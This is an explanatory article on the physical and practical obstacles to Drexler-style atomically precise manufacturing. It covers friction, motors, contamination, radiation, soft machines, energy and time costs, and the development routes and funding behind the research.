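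The friction was so low that the team could not run the simulation long enough to see the rotor slow down. Instead, they calculated the friction from the rotor's random jitter. The same collisions with vibrating atoms both jostle a rotor and slow it, and a theorem of statistical physics relates the two effects. They checked the method on one carbon nanotube spinning inside another, where they could also measure the slowing directly, and the two results agreed. The bonded rotor had 120 times less drag than the nanotubes. At 16 billion turns a second, friction dissipated about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ joules per turn, less than a 250th of kT.

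This calculation is encouraging for rigid machines, but the researchers who did it favour such machines, and nobody can make the molecule yet. The simulated rotor also drove no load, and the team held some atoms fixed, a shortcut Jones had criticised in other simulations.

This tiny loss adds up when many rotors run close together. A cubic millimetre packed with these joints, all turning at 16 billion turns a second, would give off about 1,200 watts of heat. Running them a thousand times slower would cut that to about a milliwatt, because the power lost to this kind of drag is proportional to the square of the speed. Friction therefore limits how fast a dense machine can run but does not stop it from working. High friction between matching surfaces is an objection only to designs that use them, and mismatched or bonded joints can avoid it.

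### The missing motor

Jones describes Drexler's electrostatic motor as a Van de Graaff generator run backwards. In the generator, a moving belt carries electric charge to a metal dome and builds up a high voltage there. In the motor, a voltage puts charge on one part of a rotor's rim, electric forces pull that part round, and the charge leaves on the other side. Electrons reach the rim by tunnelling across a small gap, because metal surfaces that touched would probably stick together.

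Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes a theoretical power density for the motor from *Nanosystems* of more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, or a megawatt per cubic millimetre. The passage adds that cooling would presumably prevent a cubic metre of motors from running continuously at that rate. Cooling would also be a problem for a cubic millimetre of motors, which would have to shed 10,000 watts of heat if they wasted only 1% of their power.

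Jones's main complaint was that *Nanosystems* gives only a broad outline. The motor charges its rotor by bringing it into electrical contact with materials that hold their electrons with different strengths, but Drexler did not specify those materials atom by atom. Metals are the obvious choice, but their surfaces are especially likely to rearrange. The gap also has to stay nearly constant while the parts vibrate.

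Freitas and Merkle agree that the design is missing. In their list, last updated in September 2024, they still ask for a detailed nanomotor design with atom-level simulations of at least the key components. They suggest graphene or doped diamond in place of metal. They have concentrated on mechanosynthesis, which partly explains the gap. Another explanation, from one of Jones's readers, is that the motor combines the problems of stability, heat and friction, so nobody can finish designing it before solving those.

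Petr Král and colleagues have simulated a motor based on the same general principle, described in Physics World's *Tunnelling electrons could drive nanomotors*. Its rotor has molecular arms around a carbon nanotube. Electrons tunnel onto the arms on one side and off on the other, and an electric field turns the rotor. The team expected the motor to work at room temperature and to spin at least a million times faster than biological motors. Their work shows that researchers can specify and simulate a tunnelling motor at the molecular level, though it is not a finished version of Drexler's motor.

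Simpler devices might also work. *Nanomedicine* describes Drexler's electrostatic actuator, which has plates 12 nanometres square and moves back and forth by one nanometre as the voltage changes. A fixed factory might not need molecular motors. Michael Vassar, in a reply that a reader posted under Jones's list, suggested that diamond or nanotube pistons could carry force in from a large motor outside, though someone would still have to design the pistons and their seals.

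The physicist Alex Zettl built an electric motor about 500 nanometres across in 2003, according to the American Physical Society's *Tiny Machines*, and cells contain much smaller rotary motors of a different kind. The lack of a complete diamondoid design is therefore a practical obstacle, at least until someone completes one and finds that it fails.

### Letting materials in and keeping air out

A tool reactive enough to bond to diamond will also bond to a passing water or oxygen molecule. Drexler therefore proposed a "eutactic" interior, in which the machine controls the position of every molecule.

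Laboratory vacuums come close to this for short periods. Freitas and Merkle estimate that at 10⁻⁹ torr, a typical ultra-high vacuum and about a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, a stray molecule would hit an exposed site after about 1,000 seconds, which is ample time for an experiment. If a factory left each site exposed for a microsecond, the chance of contamination would be about one in a billion per step, a million times the error rate Freitas and Merkle expect from the *Nanosystems* arm. Matching that rate would take a pressure of about 10⁻¹⁵ torr, or roughly 30 molecules per cubic centimetre.

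Such pressures are possible. Physicists who store antiprotons in sealed containers at 4 kelvin have inferred even lower pressures from how long the particles survive. A small sealed chamber also helps. Freitas and Merkle write that at 10⁻⁹ torr, a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres contains "far less than one contaminant molecule". The average is about 0.3, so roughly one box in four would contain at least one. But once any such molecules have stuck to something, no more will arrive unless the walls release gas or the box leaks.

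A factory cannot stay sealed, however, because it has to take in raw materials and let out products. Jones observed that these openings cause the trouble, as anyone who has worked with vacuum systems knows. Drexler's sorting wheel, with pockets shaped to fit one kind of molecule, was again only a rough sketch. Its biological counterparts, the pumps in cell membranes, are flexible and let some wrong molecules through. Jones therefore asked for a rigid valve that admits a chosen molecule and excludes oxygen and water "with 100% efficiency".

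No valve of any design can do that. Jones said so himself in the comments under the post, when a reader claimed that some filters achieve perfect purity. The least energy needed to move one unwanted molecule out of the clean side is

energy = kT × ln(R)

where R is the ratio between its concentrations on the dirty and clean sides. For perfect purity R is infinite, and so is the energy. But the logarithm grows very slowly. Making the clean side purer by a factor of 10²⁴ takes a minimum of only 1.4 electronvolts per molecule removed, less than half the energy of a carbon–carbon bond.

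Several imperfect filters in a row can reach extreme purity. If a fraction f of the feedstock is water, and each filter lets through a fraction r of the water that reaches it, the fraction left after n filters is

f × rⁿ

Suppose the feedstock is acetylene with 1% water, and each filter lets through one water molecule in a thousand. A kilogram of carbon requires about 2.5 × 10²⁵ acetylene molecules. After five filters, about 250 million water molecules would remain in that much feedstock. After eight, the expected number is 0.25, so most batches of that size would contain none.

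This calculation assumes that the filters fail independently. It would not hold if a crack let water past all eight, or if a contaminant fit the pockets as well as acetylene does. Jones also mentioned fouling, in which material gradually clogs a filter. One reader suggested using many parallel channels, so that a factory could shut off a clogged one and replace it.

A factory can tolerate some contamination if it can discard spoiled blocks and bypass damaged machines. The target in Freitas and Merkle's list is now exclusion with "nearly 100%" efficiency, which is more sensible. The thermodynamic limit on purity applies to every design but still allows all the purity a factory needs. Nobody has designed a rigid valve in atomic detail, so whether one can provide that purity is still a practical question. Outgoing products may be easier to handle, since a coat of hydrogen makes them much less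 reactive. An airlock would still let in a little gas each time it opened, however.

### Damage from background radiation

No seal keeps out all radiation. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on errors and damage, but Freitas and Merkle still list the effect of radiation on diamondoid machines as needing a literature review and definitive simulations.

Radiation from the ground and from space deposits about a thousandth of a joule per year in each kilogram of material. If every 100 electronvolts caused one fault, which is a pessimistic assumption, a kilogram of machinery would develop roughly 6 × 10¹³ faults a year, or two million a second. But a single arm of four million atoms would be hit only about once in 200,000 years.

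At that rate, radiation would cause as many faults in a kilogram of product in seven hours as the *Nanosystems* arm would make while building it. Diamond withstands radiation well, so the true rate is probably much lower. Even if it were a thousand times lower, faults from radiation would outnumber the building errors within a year. Building a large object with an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ is therefore of little use unless the object can also cope with later damage.

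Radiation could also interfere with the motors. *Nanomedicine* warns that cosmic rays can set off electrical arcs in machines that run at high voltage.

Shielding reduces radiation damage but never eliminates it. Some of the radiation can come from the machine's own atoms. A kilogram of carbon from plants undergoes about 230 radioactive decays a second, because living things take in carbon-14 from the air, whereas carbon from natural gas contains almost no carbon-14. The remaining damage sets a physical limit on how long any large machine can stay free of faults, but the machine can still work if the designer includes spare parts and a way to switch to them. Living cells survive the same radiation by repairing and replacing their molecules.

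### Soft machines in water

Jones would rather copy the way cells work. A soft machine consists of flexible molecules in water and uses the random collisions and sticky surfaces that would interfere with a rigid machine.

This avoids much of the trouble with stability. A designer can choose a protein or DNA strand whose desired shape is at or near its lowest energy, so it settles into that shape rather than drifting away. The machine also has no dry bearings to seize and needs no vacuum. Its pumps can let through an occasional wrong molecule, because one stray water molecule makes no difference in a machine full of water.

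Working motors are also available. Jones described how researchers had attached molecular motors from cells to artificial structures, and how Nadrian Seeman had built shapes and devices from DNA. In 2006, Jones found more than 500 papers citing one important 1998 paper on DNA nanotechnology, but only a handful of papers on Drexler's rigid machines. These counts are good evidence of which approach scientists found productive, but not of what physics allows.

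Soft machines have weaknesses too. Heat makes proteins unfold, often well below the boiling point of water, and water and oxygen slowly damage biological molecules. Soft machines are also so flexible that it is hard for them to hold a tool steady over one atom. By the formula in the previous section, a support with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre would wander by about 0.2 nanometres at room temperature, nearly the distance between neighbouring hydrogen atoms on diamond. A ribosome avoids this problem by holding both reacting molecules in the same pocket, but that method works for adding links to a chain, not for reactions at an arbitrary site on a large solid.

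The two approaches therefore suit different products. Soft machines may be better for medicine, where the surroundings are already warm and wet, but no one knows how to use them to build a dry diamond gearbox. Drexler hoped that soft machines could eventually build the first hard ones. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones said it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, but that he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

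## How much energy and time must building atom by atom take?

An assembler can turn loose molecules into an ordered object without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, as long as it gives off enough heat. This can look like a breach because the object's entropy, or disorder, falls, but the law requires only that the total entropy of the object and its surroundings never fall. A freezer, for example, turns water into orderly ice crystals, and the heat it gives off raises the entropy of the kitchen by more than the water's entropy falls.

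### The price of order

Chemists work out how much is enough with the free energy. At constant temperature and pressure it changes by

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

where ΔH is the change in the energy of the materials (mostly in their bonds), ΔS is the change in their entropy, and T is the temperature. If ΔG is negative, the process can run without outside help. If it is positive, somebody has to supply at least that much work. Only the starting materials and the products matter, so no machine can do better than ΔG, however clever it is.

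Suppose a factory turns acetylene gas into diamond and hydrogen gas. According to standard chemical tables, the materials lose entropy because most of the carbon atoms' freedom to wander disappears, and making up for this costs about 0.10 electronvolts per carbon atom. The new bonds release 1.16 electronvolts, more than ten times as much. Other feedstocks give different results:

| Feedstock | By-product | Free energy per carbon atom | Per gram of diamond |
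|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylene | Hydrogen | 1.06 eV released | 8.5 kJ released |
| Methane | Hydrogen | 0.56 eV needed | 4.5 kJ needed |
| Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | 4.1 eV needed | 33 kJ needed |

The minimum energy needed to build an intricate shape is hardly any more than for a plain one. A diamond gear and a diamond lump of the same weight have almost the same free energy, apart from the energy of the gear's extra surface. If the design also specifies which of two kinds of atom goes at each site, the minimum energy rises by at most kT ln 2 per site compared with a random mixture.

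### Landauer's limit

The same quantity appears in the theory of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information gives off heat of at least

kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin

or about 0.018 electronvolts. Before the erasure a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it always holds a 0. Halving the number of possible states lowers the cell's entropy, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much.

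Landauer's limit applies to erasing information. It does not set a minimum for moving an atom or making a bond, or even for computing in general, because a computer can in principle avoid erasing its intermediate results. A controller that erased ten bits for every atom placed would have to give off at least 0.18 electronvolts per atom, or 1.4 kilojoules per gram of carbon. Present-day chips give off thousands of times the limit for each operation. At a thousand times the limit, those ten bits would cost 180 electronvolts per atom, and the computer would produce far more heat than the chemistry. A designer can avoid most of this by sending one set of instructions to a million arms that are making identical parts. (Correcting errors also takes energy, as proofreading does in cells.)

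*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates the heat given off by the machinery itself when it moves building blocks 10 nanometres to a workpiece a million times a second. A manipulator arm gives off about 0.1 picowatts, or 0.6 electronvolts per operation. A mill, which repeats one fixed motion, gives off about 0.001 picowatts, or 0.006 electronvolts per operation. The mill's figure is only a third of Landauer's limit, but that limit applies to erasing information, and a mill repeating the same motion has none to erase.

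A figure as low as the mill's probably leaves out most of the heat from the reaction. In the hydrogen removals by Barrera and colleagues, the energy drops by about 2 electronvolts when the atom moves to the tool. In a simulation by Cowie and colleagues, the energy also falls sharply when the carbon touches the silicon. The energy released in such an abrupt drop shakes the surrounding atoms and becomes heat. A stiffer machine that controlled the atoms throughout could recover part of this energy as work, so thermodynamics doesn't require some of the heat that this design produces.

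Barrera and colleagues took microscope images at 3.2 volts and 10 picoamperes, which is 32 picowatts. One second of imaging therefore wastes 200 million electronvolts, about a hundred million times what the hydrogen transfer releases.

### Heat from one gram of carbon

One electronvolt of heat per atom placed is a reasonable round figure for a molecular factory. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the total is about 8 kilojoules per gram, enough to warm a large cup of water by about 8 °C.

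How hard it is to remove that heat depends on how fast the factory works. Building the gram in one second would produce 8 kilowatts, about the power of an electric shower. A tenth of a litre of water per second could carry this away while warming by 20 °C, if it could reach all the machinery. Building the gram in a day would produce only about 0.1 watts. Building it in a millisecond would produce 8 megawatts, and a gram of diamond that kept all the heat would warm by thousands of degrees.

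At the same heat per atom, the factory in *Nanosystems*, which is meant to make a kilogram in 10,000 seconds, would give off 800 watts of heat. That totals 2.2 kilowatt-hours, about a sixth of the electricity a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium. A design that wasted 100 electronvolts per atom would give off 80 kilowatts at that speed, but only 800 watts if it took 12 days to make the kilogram. Running more slowly would also reduce some frictional losses, which grow with speed.

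Running the factory cold, which would reduce errors, makes the heat more expensive to remove. The second law sets a minimum for the work a refrigerator must do:

work ≥ heat × (T_room − T_cold) / T_cold

With the room at 300 kelvin, removing one joule of heat takes at least 2.9 joules of work at 77 kelvin and 67 joules at 4.4 kelvin, the temperature of CBN's hydrogen experiments. At 4.4 kelvin, removing the 8 kilojoules from a gram of carbon would take at least 540 kilojoules, and real refrigerators need several times the minimum. This is a lot of energy, but supplying it is possible. Heat is a physical limit on how fast a factory of a given size and efficiency can build, but it doesn't prevent the factory from building.

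### Nineteen million years

In his 2001 Scientific American article, Smalley also made an argument about time. He imagined a single assembler that adds a billion atoms a second. It would take 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 19 million years, to build a mole of product, about 6 × 10²³ atoms.

The arithmetic is right, and the rate is generous. One of Drexler's devices, at a million atoms a second, would need 1.6 billion years to build a single gram of carbon. The number of devices a factory needs is

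devices = atoms / (rate × time)

so building a gram in a day takes about 6 × 10¹¹ tips at that rate. No improvement in speed could make one tip sufficient. It would have to place 6 × 10¹⁷ atoms a second, which is more than ten thousand in the time it takes an atom in diamond to vibrate once. Smalley's calculation therefore does establish a physical limit, but only on machines that build everything with one tip or a few. Any factory that makes visible amounts has to work in parallel.

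Making that many tips one at a time, at one per second, would take 18,000 years. Machines therefore have to make the machines, and the fastest way to start from a single one is to double repeatedly. After 39 doublings, one device becomes 5.5 × 10¹¹. If each device contained a billion atoms and placed a million atoms a second, it would take about 17 minutes to build another, and all 39 doublings would take about 11 hours. Together, the devices would weigh 11 milligrams and could produce about a gram a day.

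Smalley wrote that if a billion-atom nanobot could copy itself every second, a minute of copying would produce about 10¹⁸ nanobots, which could make 50 kilograms of product a second. At one electronvolt of heat per atom, that swarm would give off 160 megawatts while weighing only about 20 kilograms, if it were made of carbon. A single nanobot could easily lose its share of the heat, but a solid mass of them could not, so the need to remove heat would slow the copying long before the swarm reached that size.

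*Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, a paper on the Foresight Institute's website, argues that robotic mechanosynthesis without self-replication would be limited to microscopic amounts of product. That is true if people make the tips one at a time. Larger amounts require mass production, but not necessarily free-roaming robots that reproduce. Chipmakers print billions of transistors at once, and a few of today's largest processors contain about 6 × 10¹¹ in total. If somebody learned to print working tips in the same way, nothing would have to copy itself. The machines in a nanofactory could also make parts for more machines, even if no single machine could build a whole one.

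### What copying costs a bacterium

Living things seem to show that molecular building is slow. *Nature's Way*, a university course page that discusses Smalley's worry about speed, calculates that people, elephants and whales grow by only 5 to 10% of their volume a year. At that rate, making a million tonnes a year of a material as dense as water would take 10 to 20 million cubic metres of living tissue.

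Large animals, however, are a poor guide. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so 39 doublings would take 13 hours if the food lasted. In each division it forms about 1.6 billion bonds between amino acids to make proteins. That is 1.3 million bonds a second, slightly more than the number of operations per second Drexler expects from one device, although the cell uses thousands of ribosomes.

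England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower bound on the heat that such copying must produce. Jeremy England, a physicist at MIT, started from the fact that a process can be hard to reverse only if it increases total entropy:

heat/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(chance of the process / chance of its reverse)

Here ΔS is the change in the internal entropy of the system, in units of Boltzmann's constant k. In the reverse of cell division, one of two bacteria would turn back into the food it came from. Nobody will ever see this happen, but England estimated an upper limit on its probability. The reversal must be less likely than all the protein bonds in a cell breaking in water within one division time, and each of those bonds lasts about 600 years on average.

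The limit gives a minimum of about 6.7 × 10¹⁰ kT of heat per division. A real *E. coli* gives off 3.5 × 10¹¹ kT, so England concluded that it produces less than six times the minimum. The figure was less than three times in his 2012 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, before he changed his model of how a growing cell might fall apart. The answer therefore depends heavily on the odds assigned to that event, which never happens.

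MIT News reported that the result suggests bacteria could grow much faster and still obey the second law of thermodynamics. England expected the speeds of the cell's own reactions to limit growth well before thermodynamics did.

His bound also seems to mean that more durable copies take more energy to make. For one self-copying RNA molecule, he calculated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer in water, and the same reaction with DNA would have to release 16, more than it has available. Machines made of diamond would be durable too, but the minimum grows only with the logarithm of durability. Making a copy last a million times longer would add just 14 kT, or 0.36 electronvolts, for each reaction like this one.

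The physics behind the bound has held up better than its application to growth. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derived England's basic relation in a different way and said it rests on "serious physical ideas". Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepted the same framework but argued that it does not connect heat to the rates at which replicators multiply and die.

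His objection is that dying is not the reverse of being copied. Suppose a molecule X copies itself by converting a raw material A:

X + A → 2X

The exact reverse of copying needs two X molecules to meet, so its rate grows with the square of their number. It therefore cannot be the fixed death rate per molecule that the growth formula assumes. Real replicators usually decay by another route, into different products, and the heat released in copying puts no general limit on how fast that happens.

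England used the rate at which water breaks RNA, about once in four years per link, as a stand-in for the rate at which copying reverses. Kolchinsky points out that reversal can be far faster, up to one link a minute, when the by-product of copying is plentiful. He also put the measured death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula. This lowers the minimum to 7.6 kT per division, less than the energy from a single molecule of the cell's fuel.

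So designers of assemblers can't use England's figure for bacteria as a minimum for other machines. The measured heat is more useful. It is about 5 kilojoules per gram of new dry cell material, close to the 8 kilojoules assumed above for a gram of carbon. Bacteria give this off in 20 minutes without overheating, though the broth supplies them with sugar and ready-made pieces of protein, and the surrounding water cools them. But anyone who claims that fast molecular copying must produce unmanageable heat has to explain how bacteria cope with it.

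### A million operations a second

All the estimates of factory time depend on Drexler's rate of a million operations a second per device. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that smaller machines can generally run faster. Halving every dimension of an arm halves its stiffness but cuts its mass to an eighth, so the arm vibrates twice as fast.

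With a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, the four-million-atom arm in *Nanosystems* would vibrate about 5 billion times a second. A microsecond is long enough for about 5,000 vibrations, which gives the arm time to move and settle. If the tip travels 100 nanometres in that time, its average speed is 0.1 metres a second, much slower than walking pace.

Most biological machines are slower than this. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, and the main enzyme that copies DNA in *E. coli* adds about 1,000 letters a second. A few enzymes reach a million reactions a second, but they work on small molecules that drift in and out. The proposed rate is ambitious but exceeds no mechanical limit. Whether each reaction can happen that fast depends on its energy barrier.

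Laboratory work is slower by a factor of hundreds of millions. This comparison is rough, because the main text of Cowie and colleagues' paper gives yields but no time per operation. In the hydrogen removal that Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, they approached the atom four times and took an image after each approach. Including the images before and after, they took at least seven. If each took a minute, removing one atom would take seven minutes, about 400 million times as long as Drexler's microsecond.

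Nearly all of that time is spent taking images rather than carrying out the reaction. An operator could work much faster by skipping the images, but a step that fails 7% of the time is too unreliable to leave unchecked. The microscope is also slow. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) says the basic design of STMs has barely changed since 1982, and that they will need "dramatic re-engineering" before they can serve as manufacturing tools. It suggests more stable tips, faster motors and controllers, and micromachined devices that could work in parallel.

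Even if engineers made each operation a thousand times faster and ran a million tips at once, building a gram of carbon at one atom per operation would still take about 670 million years. Better microscopes might build the first few devices, but making products large enough to hold would require those devices to build more devices, or some other way to make hundreds of billions of tips.

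## How much of the obstacle is tools, money and labour?

The best tools for building molecular machines would be other molecular machines, and the kind Drexler proposes does not exist yet. Toolmakers once faced a similar problem, because to make an accurately flat metal plate they seemed to need another flat plate to check it against. They solved it by scraping three plates until each fitted both of the others, which made the plates flatter than anything they had started with. Two plates can fit together when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if all of them are flat.

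Molecular engineers already have two supplies of atomically exact parts. Chemists can make trillions of identical copies of a small molecule, and laboratories can order proteins and DNA in almost any sequence. One proposed route would use these small molecules as tips for scanning probes, then improve the probes until they can build better tips. The other would start with proteins and DNA in water and move in stages to stiffer materials. Among the people GiveWell interviewed, Moriarty, who works with probes, was more enthusiastic about the first route. Drexler, Jones and Adam Marblestone of MIT thought the second was more promising.

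### Starting with a microscope

The microscope route could run as follows:

1. Chemists make tool molecules, and a microscope uses them one at a time. CBN has reached this stage on silicon.
2. Researchers learn to reload the tools, and use them to build better ones.
3. The tools build small rigid parts and free them from the surface.
4. Grippers put the parts together into small positioning devices, which take over from the microscope.
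5. These devices build more devices, until there are enough to make visible products.

In 2007 researchers were stuck on the first step. John Randall of Zyvex Labs wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Proceedings of the Roadmap Working Group* that microscopes had been able to position a tip precisely enough since IBM arranged xenon atoms into letters. Researchers still lacked a tip that could hold a molecule in the right orientation and reliably release it. Theorists had designed one for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, but nobody had made it or worked out how to reload it. CBN's later tool for carbon pairs can still be used only once.

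Randall suggested a way to start without such a tip. It resembles the phosphine method described earlier, but uses a gas that deposits silicon wherever the microscope has removed hydrogen. The new silicon arrives with hydrogen attached, so growth stops after one layer. The operator then removes hydrogen in a new pattern and lets in more gas, building up a shape layer by layer. This avoids carrying atoms, but it needs a suitable gas for each material, and the tip can't force a reaction that doesn't happen readily.

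### Starting in water

For the other route, Drexler described to GiveWell a printer made of biological molecules that assemble themselves in water. Its head would move along three axes in steps of about a nanometre, and light signals from outside would control it. The head could remove a protective chemical group from the surface at each chosen site, and building blocks drifting in the water would then attach only there. Drexler would use soft machines like this to develop harder ones.

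Such a printer needs a stiffness of only 0.004 newtons per metre to keep its head steady to one nanometre, according to the formula for thermal spread. The diamondoid arm in the earlier examples had a stiffness of 20, about 5,000 times as much. Diamond is a few hundred times stiffer than protein, and thicker, shorter parts could supply the rest of the increase. The change could happen in stages, because materials such as silica are intermediate in stiffness. Single-celled algae called diatoms already use proteins to grow silica shells in water, although they do not control where each atom goes.

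Researchers have built several of the pieces that Drexler's printer would need. Since 2006 they have used a method called DNA origami to fold long DNA strands into designed shapes about 100 nanometres across. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger, Friedrich Simmel and colleagues built a DNA arm on a platform 55 nanometres wide and swung it between positions in milliseconds with electric fields. In 2022 a team that included Hendrik Dietz made a rotary DNA motor, also driven by an electric field. The same year David Baker's group designed protein axles and rotors that assemble themselves, though the rotors do not turn in a chosen direction. The printer would need a frame, a moving arm, a motor and a way to add material at chosen sites. Making all of these work together is much harder than making each one separately.

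Jones doubts that soft machines can lead to hard ones. In *Soft Machines*, he objected that Drexler's plan crosses between "two completely incompatible environments" and two incompatible design approaches, and asked for a concrete proposal.

Drexler's answer, as GiveWell recorded it in 2015, is to move gradually from solvent to mechanical transport. Water carries molecules to a site without a conveyor, and collisions turn them until they fit, so designers should keep these benefits for as long as they can. They could first control where a molecule goes but leave its orientation to random tumbling. They could then add more mechanical transport while the machine still works in liquid, and use less solvent as the machinery improves.

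This deals with transport better than with chemistry. An ethynyl radical binds hydrogen more tightly than a water molecule does, so in water it would soon react with the nearest molecule and be useless. Most organic solvents contain plenty of hydrogen too. At some stage the machines would have to build a sealed dry space, or work in an unusual liquid that their tools did not react with. Drexler has not written extensively about this stage. The transition would break no physical law, but the lack of a plan is a serious practical obstacle, because nobody can estimate the cost of steps that haven't been described.

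### One hundred open problems

Of the 100 lettered entries in the Nanofactory Collaboration list, 55 concern mechanosynthesis, 22 concern the handling and assembly of finished parts, 15 concern the design of machines and factories, and 8 concern working in parallel. The category with the fewest entries is not necessarily the easiest. Freitas and Merkle say that they have worked mostly on mechanosynthesis and that the list is "almost certainly incomplete".

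The table gives examples of what is missing in four areas. The division into knowledge, instruments and labour is not Freitas and Merkle's, and some entries could go in more than one column.

| Area | Missing knowledge | Missing instruments | Missing labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning | How to locate one tool relative to another | A positioner that returns to the same spot within 0.02–0.05 nanometres | Software that runs every step from a blueprint |
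| Handling parts | Whether moving parts rearrange when they touch | Grippers that let go on command | Assembly sequences for particular products |
| Working in parallel | Error rates in large assembly systems | Arrays of precise manipulators | Software for planning the flow of work |
| System design | How hydrogen moves through diamondoid parts | Sensors for the inside of a factory | Libraries of standard parts; a detailed motor design |

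A larger team could do much of the labour now. At least seven entries are requests for reviews of existing research, on subjects such as friction, radiation damage and diamond turning to graphite. A few specialists could write such a review in months, yet these requests were still on the list when Freitas and Merkle last changed it in September 2024. Designing a motor atom by atom would take much longer, but that work could also begin with existing software.

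The missing instruments are harder to supply. Freitas and Merkle say the positioner is the most urgent experimental need. It must return to the same spot after a round trip of one micrometre, which is a stricter requirement than the precise short movements Randall described. They also want a coordinate system that covers tens of micrometres. A diamond frame 50 micrometres wide expands by about 0.05 nanometres for every degree it warms, so its temperature must stay constant to within a fraction of a degree. Laboratories can control temperature that closely, so thermal expansion does not rule out the instrument.

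Grippers have the sticky fingers problem on a larger scale. Two flat diamond faces in contact adhere with an energy of roughly half an electronvolt per square nanometre. Pulling a part off a gripper that touches it over 10 square nanometres would take about 5 electronvolts, nearly 200 times kT, so heat alone would not release it. As with a tool molecule, the part has to stick more strongly to the workpiece than to the gripper, which a designer can arrange by giving the gripper a smaller contact area. Finished parts are easier to position than atoms in one respect, because the gripper only has to be accurate enough to put the part in the right fit rather than a wrong one.

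Some of the missing knowledge might conceal a physical limit:

- Parts that are stable alone might bond or rearrange when they press against each other. If this happened to every useful pair of surfaces, it would rule out sliding diamondoid machinery. Designers could still use rotors that turn on single bonds.
- Two tools might be unable to reach one site together, as Moriarty warned. Freitas and Merkle report that groups working with pairs of probes have met "fundamental limits" on how close the rounded tips can get. A designer could instead choose reactions that need only one tool.
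- Hydrogen might move through diamondoid walls, taking protection from one surface or contaminating another. The rate would depend on the energy barriers inside the material, which calculations and experiments could measure.

Freitas and Merkle expect early builders to need a check after each reaction step, but think that working on a massive scale probably requires reactions reliable enough to run without one. If some reactions always needed checking, a factory would have to check them quickly and in parallel, which would make the factory slower and more complicated but not impossible.

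Freitas and Merkle compare the task with computing. Building a kilogram of diamond would take about 50 × 10²⁴ operations, and they estimate that a desktop computer performs 10²⁴ transistor operations a day without a mistake, so one computer would match that number in 50 days. This shows that people can organise that many operations, but a transistor switches the same electrons back and forth, while a tip needs a new load of atoms each time.

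### Who has paid for the work

The 2015 US budget included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme. Yet GiveWell found no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing, though much of the wider research was relevant to it. The defence research agency DARPA has also funded related work on building with probe tips. Organisations devoted to Drexler's idea had very little money. In 2013 the Foresight Institute took in about $814,000 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing $2,194.

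The 2007 roadmap was the most organised American attempt to agree on a route. Its sponsors included the Waitt Family Foundation, Battelle, Sun Microsystems and Zyvex Labs. The Foresight Institute lists 39 contributed papers and four workshops, three of them at national laboratories. Drexler later said it had little visible effect, perhaps because it lacked influential participants and the right sponsors, and its recommendations were too diffuse.

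In Britain, Moriarty's project on "matter compilation" won about $1.7 million of government money, according to Jones. His group tried to work on diamond, but its surface was so hard to image that they switched to silicon after about ten months.

CBN's budget was far larger. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) announced C$40 million for a C$220 million project. The first products were meant to be security features that forgers could not copy. *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification with $220-million nanotechnology R&D* (Henderson, 2019) reported that the project would run for five years and that the company planned to hire 212 researchers and technicians. The parent company would provide the rest of the money. Its chief counsel said that until then "no one has been prepared to throw the money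 at it".

Those were plans, and actual spending and staffing may have differed. NextBigFuture's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* mentions a report of about US$30.6 million in total funding. C$40 million was worth almost exactly that at the 2019 exchange rate, so the figure probably covers only the government's share. NextBigFuture also traces the effort back to 2009, when the effort's second employee joined. The carbon paper by Cowie and colleagues has 47 authors, which roughly indicates the size of the scientific team.

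CBN's planned budget of C$220 million was about US$168 million in 2019. Jones had told GiveWell that about $150 million over ten years would significantly advance the field, although he would have spent it on soft machines. A single advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion, about 60 times CBN's budget. CBN's project is therefore large for this field but small for an attempt to start a new manufacturing industry.

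### Difficulty or neglect?

Drexler blames the slow progress on neglect. He told GiveWell that misconceptions about feasibility were widespread and that research projects concentrated on shorter-term problems. A 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering gives this some support. The two academies knew of no funding agency that had supported research on mechanical assemblers, and gave serious scientific objections as the reason. But two of the main objections were Smalley's fat-fingers and sticky-fingers arguments, which rule out only some designs. If funders relied on those arguments, they also rejected designs that the arguments don't rule out.

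Jones blames technical difficulty. He said that Eigler's work on moving atoms had attracted investment, but that funding fell when the hoped-for advances did not follow. In the comments on Soft Machines, he argued that a few million dollars is a small part of a national science budget, and that hardly anyone applied for it because very few scientists thought Drexler's machines had "the remotest chance of working". He contrasted this with DNA nanotechnology. Its leading researchers also complained about funding, and no government had organised a large programme for it, but several hundred people joined the field because they found the early results promising. Jones also recalled that another physicist, Laurence Eaves, had said "I don't see any show-starters" to Drexler's supporters at the Nottingham debate.

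Scientists' choices are useful evidence, but they depend on more than physics. One of Jones's readers replied that an unpopular subject is a risky career choice. Another said he needed less than $1 million for experiments and did not know where to apply for a grant that small. DNA researchers could also use methods and equipment that biologists had already paid for.

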